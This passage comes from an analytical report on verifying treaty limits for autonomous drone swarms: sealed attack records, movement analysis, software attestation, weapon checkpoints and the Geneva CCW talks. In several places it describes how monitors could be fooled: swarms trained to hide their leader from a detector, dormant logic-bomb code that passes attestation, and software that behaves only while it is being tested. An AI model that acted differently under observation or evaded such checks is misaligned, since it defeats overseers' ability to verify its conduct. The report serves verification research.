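A drone that lost contact with its operator before receiving approval to attack would have to hold its fire. This would put a state that obeyed the treaty at a disadvantage against one that cheated, because jamming would stop only the obedient state's attacks. Sauer lists protection against disrupted communications among the main military attractions of autonomy. The sealed records do not reduce the temptation to let drones attack without approval.

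Armies can limit the disadvantage in some cases by using fibre-optic cables to keep the operator in contact. An operator can also approve an attack while the link still works and let the drone steer itself the rest of the way, as in Auterion's demonstration. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 200 metres take about seven seconds. If the link failed 10 kilometres away, the drone would fly for six minutes, during which the target could surrender or a civilian bus could stop beside it. A treaty would therefore need to limit how long an approval remains valid.

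Jamming can also leave the record of a lawful attack incomplete, because a drone that is about to destroy itself may be unable to send its last data to the control station. A state that let its drones attack without approval could blame jamming for the gaps in its records. Inspectors might accept this explanation for a few attacks in an area where they knew jamming was heavy, but they would have no clear limit on how many to accept.

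Wartime secrecy may be an even greater obstacle. Gubrud and Altmann assume that states will accept inspections and share some data if the scheme strictly limits what they reveal. A one-year delay makes the footage less sensitive, but a war can last longer than that. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was in its fifth year in 2026. Old recordings could still show an enemy how well a drone's camera works or how its operators choose targets.

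A government might also fear what the footage would reveal about its own conduct. The Washington Post describes a video in which a Russian soldier sees a drone close to him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The video then cuts out, and a second one shows his body. A government that gave such a recording to an international body could face questions about whether the soldier was trying to surrender.

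If a state refused to hand over a record, the international body would still know that the record existed, because it would already hold the hash. Repeated refusals would raise suspicion but wouldn't prove guilt. The state could also claim that enemy fire had destroyed the console holding the record, unless the treaty required copies elsewhere. If the state left the treaty, as Russia left the CFE Treaty during its war in Ukraine, the scheme would provide no further evidence.

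In a surprise attack, the scheme would not meet Nitze's standard even with full cooperation, because the records would arrive months too late. They could deter such an attack only if the attacker feared the later consequences.

### Evidence from wrecks and behaviour

Kallenborn also wants to check for violations during or after combat, but with evidence that does not require the accused state's cooperation. Investigators would examine captured drones, measure how quickly a swarm reacted, and study how it adapted to unexpected events. They might also use intercepted orders and public information about the state's doctrine and training.

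A wreck could provide strong evidence of whether a drone operated autonomously. Kallenborn thinks a drone with no means of receiving commands probably did, and one without a specialized AI chip probably could not have. The inference from a missing chip is doubtful for simple weapons. Sauer classes the Israeli Harpy, which attacks only radars, as autonomous, and notes that automatic weapons do not necessarily need modern AI.

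Many drones would fall between these cases. A drone whose wreck contains a radio and a capable processor could have attacked under human control or autonomously, and its flight log might show its route but not who approved the strike. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn accepts that forensic work will not catch every violation but hopes that it can deter the worst ones.

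Sealed records could provide better evidence about an individual attack, since they would include what the operator saw and did. Kallenborn's methods are more likely to find drones that a state never declared. The two would work well together, because an unusually fast attack or a suspicious wreck could prompt the international body to request a particular record. The state could use that record to answer a false accusation.

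### What researchers have built so far

Nobody has built or tested the complete scheme. Gubrud and Altmann called it a "conceptual sketch" in 2013, and in 2024 Altmann still listed most of the practical work as unfinished. Engineers could begin by testing the glass boxes, software and data links in simulations. They also need to devise rules for drones that destroy themselves, decide how to include automatic defences, and study systematically how a state might cheat. Hardware tests would come later and require governments to cooperate. Altmann suggests following the example of projects such as Britain and Norway's joint work on nuclear verification.

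The cryptography is much more mature. Hash functions are already widely used, and researchers have applied them to a similar problem of military secrecy. In 2005, a US National Academies report suggested that nuclear states could exchange sealed declarations of their stockpiles and reveal them gradually. Perry describes a working version that tracks individual warheads as they move between sites. Either side can challenge the other to reveal selected entries, and the software can prove that a change obeys the treaty without disclosing the details. Its developers have published the code, and in 2023 they showed a prototype to the US State Department.

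Perry's system uses an American and a Russian hash function together, so it remains secure even if one of them is flawed. A drone treaty could copy this to avoid an argument about whose standard to trust. But the warhead system handles several updates a day, whereas the swarm in the example would generate 300 records in a minute. The warhead system also starts from inventories that both governments have strong reasons to keep accurate, because a mistake could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon. An error in a drone's attack record would be less dangerous to the drone's owner, who might even benefit from a false entry.

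States could try part of the scheme without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. If another government then accused a state of letting a drone choose its own targets, as in Libya, the state could release the recording and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it. But because participation would be voluntary, the state could withhold any incriminating recordings.

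## Experiments that infer a swarm's organization from its movements

Sealed records are useful only if the accused state hands them over, but rivals can track its drones with radar and cameras without its help. If those tracks showed whether a ground computer was directing the drones, one drone was leading the rest, or the drones were organizing themselves, a rival could check the self-organization clause without seeing any software.

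Biologists and engineers have developed several ways to infer a group's organization from its movements. Their experiments come from animal research and military defence, and none addresses treaty verification.

### Who turns first

The best-known method comes from a study of homing pigeons. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted pigeons with GPS loggers and released them in flocks of up to ten. If one bird turned and another repeatedly made the same turn a moment later, they inferred that the second was following the first. For drones, the method would work like this:

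1. Work out each drone's direction of flight at every moment, ignoring its speed.
2. Compare the direction of drone i at time t with the direction of drone j after a delay τ. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Average the cosine over the whole track to get the agreement for that delay.
4. Repeat this for many delays, including negative ones, and find the delay with the highest agreement. If it is positive, j follows i. If it is negative, i follows j.

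As a formula,

C_ij(τ) = average over t of [ v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ) ]

where v is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of flight. Multiplying two such arrows in this way gives the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose an observer records the headings of three drones once a second, in degrees from their original course.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
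| Drone P | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Drone R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

With no delay, the headings of P and Q match in four of the eight seconds and differ by 30 degrees in the other four, so the average cosine is 0.93. With a delay of one second, they match every time.

| Agreement at a delay of | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
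| P, then Q | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Q, then R | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| P, then R | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Q therefore lags P by one second, and R lags Q by one second and P by two. These delays would be the same whether the three form a chain with P at its head, which is the more obvious explanation, or Q and R both watch P and R reacts more slowly.

*Spatio-Temporal Structure of Hooded Gull Flocks* explains that the height of the peak shows how closely one animal copies another. Real tracks never match perfectly, so researchers have to choose how high the peak must be to count as evidence of following. With a threshold of 0.5, Nagy and colleagues found a clear leader and follower in 63% of pairs. A later study of football players, described in *Beyond boundaries*, required more than 0.99.

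The pigeons' average delay was 0.37 seconds, and the loggers recorded their positions five times a second. A radar that updated each track every four seconds could easily miss such short delays.

### Why the drone in front seems to lead

An analyst using this method can mistake a drone's position for influence. Suppose two drones fly the same preset route at 20 metres a second, one 30 metres behind the other. The second reaches every bend 1.5 seconds after the first, so it appears to be following, although neither drone has any information about the other. *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking* reports this effect in simulated pairs moving along a common path. *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks* reports that in real gull flocks, too, the delay between two birds matched the distance between them divided by their speed.

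An observer could compare the delay between two drones' turns with the distance between the drones. If they turned 0.4 seconds apart, too soon for the second to have reached the point where the first turned, flying the same route in single file would not explain the delay. But a ground computer could still have ordered both turns.

Even a drone that actually leads the others may not have been assigned to do so. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* describes a simulation in which a difference in speed was enough to make one bird lead. A slightly faster drone might come to lead a group in the same way, without any instruction in its software.

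*Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (2014) describes another way to find leaders. In a simulated swarm, 15% of the members had a hidden preference for moving to the right. These leaders did not stand out to the eye, but a statistical measure showed that they received less information from the rest of the swarm than the followers did. This method does not depend on who turns first, but it can't show whether the leaders got their goal from an operator or settled on it themselves.

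### Recognizing how a swarm divides its targets

The experiments closest to the self-organization clause come from the US Naval Postgraduate School. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (2024), Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues simulated battles between ten attackers and ten unarmed defenders on a flat plane. The attackers either divided the defenders among themselves or chose targets by distance alone, so that several could chase the same one. They steered either toward a target's current position or toward the point where they expected to intercept it. Together, these options gave four tactics.

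The researchers simulated 4,800 battles and trained neural networks to identify the tactic from the attackers' positions and velocities alone. The best networks were right up to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They needed only 20 time steps, about 15% of an average battle. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved as the swarms grew from 10 to 100 vehicles.

When the researchers added random errors to the velocity data, with a typical size of half the attackers' top speed, accuracy fell to about 80%. The errors made it harder to identify how the attackers steered than how they chose targets, which is encouraging for the self-organization clause.

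These figures come from much better data than a foreign radar would collect. The networks received every attacker's complete track, with no attacker mistaken for another. All the attackers used the same tactic throughout. Peltier and colleagues looked at recordings from a real swarm competition between US military academies but did not use them, because they covered only about ten battles, which were complicated by vehicle failures and communication problems.

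A more basic problem is that the networks can detect that the drones share a division of targets, but not who made it. Each drone could work out the assignments for itself, or a ground computer could work them out and transmit them. The same calculation would produce the same tracks in either case. The self-organization clause forbids drones from working out the assignments themselves, but permits transmitting them from the ground if an operator makes them.

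### Provoking a reaction

Observers may learn more if they disturb the swarm. In a second simulation study, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (2025), Peltier and colleagues varied the number and movements of the defenders. A network trained with different numbers of defenders was right 75 to 94% of the time when only two to five defenders faced ten attackers. Defenders that flew straight at the attackers revealed the least, probably because the attackers hardly had to manoeuvre. Defenders that spread out over a wide angle generally revealed more.

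Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025), in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, used a single robot to find a group's hidden leader. The robot moved in among the group, pushed against its members, and updated its estimate of which one was leading. The researchers trained it in simulation on groups of 15 and tested it on groups of 19. It identified the leader in 75.8% of 1,000 trials, and in 70.7% when the group moved faster, compared with about 5% for guessing. When the robot was wrong, it usually reported low confidence.

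They also tested the method on real wheeled robots, with seven in the group and one as the prober. In the trial they describe in most detail, the method found the leader within 100 seconds. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured every robot's position 120 times a second, which made the task easier than it would be outdoors.

The method assumes that the swarm has exactly one leader. In a leaderless swarm, it would still divide the probability of being the leader among the members, and an observer might mistake the member with the highest probability for a leader. Low confidence could mean that the swarm has no leader or that the prober has failed to find one.

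### Swarms that hide their leader

An armed force has good reason to hide a lead drone, because an enemy that identified it could shoot it down and disable the group. In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find the leader among nine simulated quadcopters. Given five seconds of error-free positions at a time, the network identified the leader in 86.9% of tests on ordinary flocks.

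The researchers then adjusted the flock's control settings over 50 rounds while the network kept learning. They favoured settings that kept the flock together and made the leader harder to find. The resulting flocks flew well and revealed less about their leader, although they tended to be slightly slower and less smooth. Leaders were harder to hide on routes made of straight lines.

The 2019 method fooled a network, but Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that people could still pick out the leader when robots used it. They trained simulated robots to reach a goal, trained a network to spot the leader, and then retrained the robots with a penalty whenever the network succeeded. People found the leader harder to identify in the retrained group.

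A state breaking the self-organization clause would need the opposite disguise, making self-organizing drones look as if they were following orders. None of these experiments tested that, but similar training could reward it. Better detection could also lead to better disguises, and Bachoumas and Artemiadis propose using their prober to train groups with a leader to look more decentralized.

### Identical tracks from different kinds of control

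Tracks may not reveal how a group is organized, even when the group isn't disguising it. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) conclude that an observer with complete tracks cannot tell whether a group is a swarm. Their example is six robots moving around a circle, evenly spaced and at a constant speed. The robots could be following preset paths, reacting to whatever they see in front of them, or running a program designed to keep them in a circle. They could even be parts of a single rotating object, like the figures on a merry-go-round.

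A group's organization is hardest to infer when the group never meets anything unexpected, as in this deliberately simple example. If a gust pushed one robot off course and the others adjusted their spacing, simple preset paths would no longer explain the movement, but a central computer that tracked all six robots and sent new orders still would.

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten quadcopters outdoors in France. Each drone had its own control program, which responded to the positions and headings of two influential neighbours, but the commands reached the drones through a ground control centre belonging to a drone-show company. The group would have looked decentralized from its movements, although a radio receiver would have picked up a ground station sending commands to every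 drone.

Such an analysis also needs frequent position data. The drones in this experiment reported their positions once a second, which was too infrequent to measure the group accurately, so the researchers had to process the tracks before analysing them.

### What observers could learn from an exercise

European states already invite foreign observers to some large exercises. At a swarm exercise, observers with good cameras and radar could probably tell whether different drones had been assigned different targets, but they could not tell whether the drones or a ground computer had assigned them. They would also learn nothing about functions that the host had switched off for the exercise.

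Errors would also add up over many exercises. Suppose a rival watches 200 exercises in a year, and drones take over one another's targets in ten of them. If a classifier is right 97% of the time both for exercises with takeovers and for those without, it will flag about ten exercises correctly and six wrongly. At 80% accuracy, it will flag eight correctly and 38 wrongly. These flags might help the rival decide which exercises to examine more closely, but they would be weak grounds for an accusation.

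Accidental losses would provide better evidence. If 2% of the drones in a 200-drone exercise failed in flight, observers would have four chances to see whether another drone took over a lost drone's target. They would still need to know each drone's original target, perhaps from a plan the host handed over before take-off.

### Jamming the link and removing a drone

States could agree to create such losses on purpose. Observers might choose a drone after take-off and have the host switch off the drone's radio and land it without warning the other drones. They could also ask the host to shut down the ground transmitter, then use their own receivers to confirm that it was silent. This would have the same effect as jamming the link but would not reveal which frequencies an enemy should jam.

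The table shows what would probably happen to a missing drone's target under four kinds of control.

| Test | Fixed plan | Ground computer | Lead drone giving orders | Self-organizing drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a drone | Target stays free | Another drone takes it | Another drone takes it, unless the leader was removed | Another drone takes it |
| Cut the ground link | No change | Drones stop or follow a stored plan | No change | No change |
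| Cut the link, then remove a drone | Target stays free | Target stays free | Another drone takes it, unless the leader was removed | Another drone takes it |

The combined test is much more informative than either test alone. If another drone takes over the target while the ground link is down, no operator can have ordered the change at that moment. The takeover would break the self-organization clause whether a lead drone or the group made the decision. However, the drone could be following an instruction given before launch, so the treaty would have to say whether operators may assign backup targets in advance.

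If a treaty set different rules for groups with a leader, observers would have to remove more drones. Removing a random half of the group would have a 50% chance of including the leader, and three independent tests would have an 88% chance of including it at least once. A designated deputy could still take over and hide the effect of the leader's removal.

Removing a drone could also test whether a light show follows a script, as light shows usually do. Horaira simulated swarms of up to 300 drones that formed pictures without a central planner. The drones filled positions in order of priority, so any number of them could make a recognizable image. A missing drone would leave a gap in a scripted show, but Horaira's swarm could repair the picture.

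Cutting only the ground link could mislead observers. In the French experiment, it would have stopped the local rules from steering the drones, so a group that followed those rules would have looked centrally directed. The result would also depend on which links were down, so an agreed test would have to specify them. Chinese claims that Atlas can operate with "zero signal" omit this detail.

Flying an intruder drone at a swarm would be a poor test of the self-organization clause. When Verdoucq and colleagues did this to their group, the drones turned or spread apart and were flying in close alignment again within five or six seconds. A fixed plan would not have produced that response, but it would not show a violation, because the clause allows drones to settle their spacing and routes among themselves.

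To test the autonomy clause, observers could place dummy targets on the range and cut the link before an operator had approved any attack. If the drones attacked anyway, this would show that they can attack without approval. If they did not attack, they might still be able to, because they could be running different software that day.

A state could undermine any test of this kind by disabling the takeover function before the observers arrived. It would have a reason to do so, because a takeover would count against it under a type rule. Choosing drones at random from a front-line unit would not prevent this, because technicians could change the software on hundreds of drones within the 36 hours' notice that inspectors gave under the CFE Treaty.

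The tests would also reveal military secrets, including how long it takes another drone to take over a lost drone's target. If Horaira's fading claims had a half-life of five seconds, observers would see a gap of at least seven half-lives, or 35 seconds. To hide this delay, the host could show only the drones' positions before the loss and several minutes afterwards, which would still reveal whether another drone had taken over.

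Probing from inside the group would reveal more. *Local Topology Inference of Mobile Robotic Networks under Formation Control* (2022) describes a robot that moves among others to work out which of them respond to which, and notes that an attacker could use the result to find the most influential robot. A host would be more likely to accept the removal test, because observers stay outside the group. But a drone's leaving a target free would count as evidence of compliance only if the observers knew that the drone was running the same software it would use in war.

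## Inspecting the software and chips inside a drone

Inspectors would have to look inside a drone to find out which software it runs. They would find code written by engineers and often neural-network weights, which are numbers set during training. They would also find the processors, radios, cameras and wiring that determine what the software can control.

An inspector could search readable code, such as an auction program like the one described earlier, for the lines that let a drone take over another's target and the lines that release a weapon. This wouldn't work on a file of neural network weights, because the network's behaviour comes from all the numbers together. Inspectors can learn a drone's capabilities from its hardware, as they can from captured wrecks, but they can rarely use it to predict what the drone will do.

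Established treaty checks do little for software. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, write that such checks cover where an item is, how many a state has, whether a measurable property stays within a threshold, and who trades it. But data has no fixed location, anyone can copy it without leaving a reliable trace, and armed forces use much the same software and hardware as companies. Reinhold and Reuter add that people made cyberspace and can change its technical rules. For drones, this would mean designing the electronics and software so that a foreign inspector can check them.

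### Opening only the parts that control the weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a design of this kind that does not require inspectors to read all of a drone's software. Many experts had assumed that they would need to, since any unread part might hide a program that controls the weapon. Mittelsteadt divides the drone into subsystems. The owner opens some to inspectors as "verification zones" and may keep others closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that AI could control anything in a quarantine zone.

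The weapon-release system would be a verification zone, and an inspector would trace where its instructions come from. The inspector can rule out an attack ordered by software if the instructions can come only from another open zone, which accepts commands from a human operator, but not if they can come from a closed navigation computer. A short program called a checkpoint would sit between the zones and block unauthorized instructions. It might let the navigation computer send target coordinates but not an order to fire.

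Under the illustrative autonomy clause, the checkpoint would release a weapon only after an operator had approved that attack. It would also enforce the self-organization clause by rejecting any target that an operator had not assigned to that drone. In the auction example, drone B could still bid for target 1 and fly there, but it could not drop a bomb on it. The design suits drones that carry separate weapons. If a drone attacks by crashing into its target, the checkpoint can control only the fuse, and a heavy drone may do serious damage without exploding.

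Mittelsteadt expects existing systems to be too interconnected for this and suggests introducing the zones gradually in new models. Four years later, how to translate arms control commitments into rules that a machine can check was still an open question, according to Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Engineers have made much more progress with another of Mittelsteadt's suggestions, hashing a drone's software to detect changes.

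### Remote attestation step by step

In the simplest version, inspectors hash the code of a drone they have examined, keep the hash, and compare it with a new one at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagined a device on the drone that would broadcast the hash from time to time. But the drone's owner could program it to broadcast the approved hash while running a different program.

Remote attestation is a way to prevent this with a protected chip and a random number. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a general design in January 2023, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Applied to a drone, the procedure would have five steps:

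1. The two states agree on an approved version of the software, including any network weights, and the inspector records its hashes. The chip's manufacturer stores a secret key in each protected chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the drone starts, a small program in permanent memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the flight software. Because each program is measured by the one before, an altered program cannot hide its own alteration.
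3. The inspector sends the drone a new random number.
4. The protected chip combines this number with the hashes and signs the result with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the answer contains the right number, and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

Without the random number, a state could record a correct answer, change the software, and later give the inspector the recorded answer.

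Inspectors can check every declared drone this way rather than just a sample. If 20 technicians each needed two minutes to switch on a drone and get its response, they could check 4,000 drones in under seven hours.

Researchers have adapted attestation to drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes one protocol for individual drones and another for swarms whose members keep moving in and out of contact. However, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still lists lightweight attestation for fleets of small drones as future research.

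### What a matching hash leaves open

A correct answer is good evidence that the drone started with the approved software, but not that the software complies with the treaty. If the other side has seen only a hash, it may have approved a program that attacks without permission after a certain date or on receiving a coded message. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this risk to a logic bomb, malicious code that stays dormant until something triggers it.

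A drone's settings can matter as much as its program. The same software might wait for approval of each target or attack anything in a marked zone, depending on a mission file that the operator loads before take-off. Mission files change with every flight, so their hashes could not be compared with a fixed reference, and the approved software would have to lack the option to attack anything in a zone.

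Attestation also has a different purpose in computer security. *ESAU* (2026), a design for checking large groups of connected devices, defines a secure scheme as one that an outside attacker cannot fool by altering devices or their messages. In arms control, the suspected cheater is the drone's owner, who has plenty of time to take it apart. An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can use an ordinary computer to give the approved answer on the drone's behalf. A national chip manufacturer could also keep copies of the keys it installs.

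Aarne and Petrie propose several defences for chips in data centres. States would jointly oversee production, choose finished chips at random for detailed imaging, and pay outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors would later examine random chips for signs of tampering. Aarne and Petrie think these defences would make it extremely difficult to corrupt even a few chips during production. Chips in drones would be harder to protect after production, because a state that makes millions of drones a year cannot put each one in a guarded building with cameras.

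A drone may also contain several computers. The IETF design gives the example of a large internet router, in which each component produces its own evidence and the main one passes it all on. A drone's flight controller, camera processor and radio could do the same. But if the owner hid an extra computer behind the battery and wired it to the motors, the attestation would not include it, so inspectors would still need to open some of the drones.

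If a state updated its software every week, the other side would have to approve 52 versions a year, and a delay in approval could leave the drones with a known fault. A state could also make an unapproved change within hours of passing a check, as in the earlier example of the 5,000 Larks. Daily checks by radio would shorten the time such a change could go undetected, but a drone near the front would give away its position by answering.

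Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state could stop providing verification at any moment. They think the arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by stopping too. That is a reasonable hope in peacetime, when a sudden stop would put the other side on alert, but the arrangement offers much less protection if a state stops an hour before it attacks.

Finally, attestation has the same gap as sealed attack records, because it covers only the drones that the owner declares.

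### Predicting a group from one drone's code

If a state handed over all its code and inspectors understood every line, they would know how a single drone responds to any message or sensor reading. But the group's behaviour would also depend on which messages arrived and when. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if the radio link between each pair can be working or broken, there are about 35 trillion combinations at any moment. Inspectors could simulate many of these, but nowhere near all.

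Mathematical proofs, like the one for the auction described earlier, can cover cases that nobody has simulated. But each proof relies on assumptions that may not hold in real conditions, such as when messages are lost. An inspector who relied on a proof would need to know how often the swarm would operate outside those assumptions.

The designers of a neural network may not have specified the behaviour that matters. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to fly drones by camera, penalizing it for missing its target speed, approaching obstacles too closely or flying jerkily. They then flew six real drones through narrow gates without radio messages between them or a central planner. The drones waited for and followed one another and resolved conflicts over the same space, although the researchers had not rewarded cooperation in training.

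The self-organization clause would allow all of this, since it concerns only spacing and routes. But a network trained to hit targets quickly without colliding might also learn to leave a target alone when another drone is already approaching it. The drones would then be dividing the targets among themselves, but an inspector who searched the code for an auction would not find one. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for interpreting weights are not yet good enough to show whether a network has learned to do this.

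The autonomy clause avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to each drone separately. If no drone can release a weapon without an operator's approval, no group of drones can either, however they interact. The self-organization clause would have the same advantage if each drone had a checkpoint that accepted only targets assigned by an operator. Inspectors could then concentrate on a short program in each drone and ignore most of the swarm's software.

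### Switches, radios and processors

States might prefer to rely on hardware, which is harder to change than software. Mittelsteadt notes that a program cannot fire a weapon that is not connected to the computer. A drone's weapon circuit could have a switch that only a separate receiver can close, after it receives a coded signal from the operator. Inspectors could trace the wires and test the circuit without reading any navigation code.

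A technician could later bypass the switch with a short wire, so inspectors would need to seal the circuit and check the seals. The switch would show only that the signal came from outside the drone, and a program on the ground could send that signal automatically. Sealed records of each attack are meant to address this problem. A switch that a soldier closes by hand before take-off would be even simpler, but closing it would authorize whatever the drone did afterwards.

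Negotiators could also limit the radio so that each drone can reach only a few neighbours. This would mostly slow a swarm's coordination rather than prevent it. The four drones in the auction example reached agreement even though each could contact only the next one along. In a line of 100 drones that pass on messages five times a second, a message would take about 20 seconds to travel from end to end. If the same drones flew in a square grid and each reached four neighbours, it would cross from corner to corner in under four seconds.

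Even a ban on radio links between drones would leave some coordination possible. Zhang and colleagues flew six drones without such links. *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (Schilling, Schiano and Floreano, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which three drones flew as a flock using only cameras to detect one another. Both experiments involved coordinating movement, though, and dividing up distant targets without messages would be harder. A radio limit might therefore restrict self-organization somewhat, provided inspectors could detect a second radio or a software change that restored the original radio's range.

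Limits on processors look less promising. Mittelsteadt suggested checking whether a weapon system contains a specialized AI chip, on the assumption that most AI systems would soon need one, but warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. The experiment with the gates supports this warning, since its network ran on a $21 computer, less than 5% of the price of the boards with graphics processors in comparable systems. Banning such processors would affect a vast range of civilian electronics.

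Inspectors could instead monitor the faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, that a drone's processor gives off as it works. Mittelsteadt proposed attaching a sensor that learns the drone's normal pattern and reports any departure from it. Researchers funded by the US military had already used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. But power lines, jammers and ageing circuits can alter the signals, so the sensor might raise many false alarms in the field.

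Later work has made the idea more credible but also more worrying to a drone's owner. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known types of image-recognition network on a small NVIDIA computer and could easily distinguish them by their emissions. An inspector with a sensor might therefore be able to tell if the owner had installed a different type. But the experiment identified each network's layout, and a state can retrain a network to behave differently without changing its layout. An enemy who captured a drone could also use the technique to learn about its design.

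### Why methods for data centres transfer poorly

Most of the recent work on verifying AI agreements deals with the largest models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Swarm software differs from these models in almost every way that matters for the technical checks.

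| | Training a large AI model | Running a drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Thousands of specialized chips | One small computer per drone |
| Location | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Drones in boxes, vehicles or the air |
| Power | About 10 megawatts for 10,000 leading chips | 50 kilowatts for 10,000 drones, at 5 watts each |
| Data exchanged | 2 gigabytes to update a billion weights once | 800 bytes for a table of 100 bids |
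| Chip suppliers | A handful of companies | Many companies that also supply civilian products |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that an AI data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips is large enough for satellites to find reliably, unless the owner deliberately hides it. At a hundredth of that size, the chips and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside, and their power use is similar to that of any one of millions of ordinary businesses. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, either of which could run a swarm.

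A communication limit is more useful in a data centre than in a drone swarm because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data efficiently enough to train a model together. Drones that share out targets exchange so little data that almost any working radio is fast enough.

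The data-centre methods are still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, but cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding level of auditing is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing such methods first for export controls, where governments could gain experience before relying on them in a treaty.

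### Checking how a network was trained

Some of this work could still help with drones. Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could declare its training runs and let inspectors repeat parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If a state handed over the training program, data and starting weights for a drone's network, inspectors could repeat the training and check whether they got the same weights. Attestation could then confirm that the drones were using those weights.

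Checking a network by retraining it might be easier for drones than for large models, because a network that fits on a $21 computer is small enough to retrain in full. Both sides would have to do the arithmetic in exactly the same order, since rounding differences can grow during training and change the final hash. If the hashes matched, inspectors would know which goals and examples had shaped the network. They could see, for instance, whether the designers had rewarded drones for taking over one another's targets. A match would not rule out behaviour that nobody had rewarded, such as the waiting at the gates.

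Monitoring would be much worse at finding undeclared training. Fujimoto and Benz recommend tracking the computing power that states use for military AI, according to Help Net Security. This could reveal a large project to train target-recognition software for many kinds of weapon, but a few engineers could probably train a small navigation network on ordinary computers, using too little electricity to attract attention.

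Whistleblowers and staff interviews transfer more easily to drones because they do not depend on the size of a computer. An engineer might reveal that a second version of the software exists, which inspectors could not learn from a hash of the first. But a state could limit that knowledge to a small team, whose members might be afraid to report it because there would be so few suspects.

### Protecting military secrets

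Showing inspectors only hashes keeps them from learning a drone's weaknesses, but then they cannot judge what the approved version does. Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. In 2021, experts could undo the best available scrambling in about a day. Even well-scrambled code might let an enemy test what the drone does and search for faults.

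A sealed computer might offer a better compromise. Scher and Thiergart describe processors that run only code both sides have approved and hide the data from both. Inspectors could use one to put a swarm's software through thousands of simulated attacks and receive only a count of the attacks in which a drone fired without approval. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government. The software might also detect the simulation and follow its rules only during the test.

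The secrecy problem would be smallest if both states used the same published design for the checkpoint and the weapon switch. In that part of the drone, they would need to hide only the operators' keys, and they could keep the code for navigation, target recognition and coordination secret. Inspectors would need to check that every path to the weapon ran through the shared part. They would still have no assurance that the shared part would stay in the drone during a war, which Aarne and Petrie list among their unsolved problems. An army that expected heavy jamming would have a strong reason to store replacement circuits without the switch.

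## The 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Inspectors can check a drone only against a rule that states have agreed on. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and on 4 September 2026 their experts adopted a non-binding list of elements that a future agreement might contain. Drafts of the list included limits that would directly affect swarms, but no way for one state to check whether another was complying.

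### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that each of the convention's five protocols regulates one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. This gives the major military powers a reason to take part, since the others cannot outvote them.

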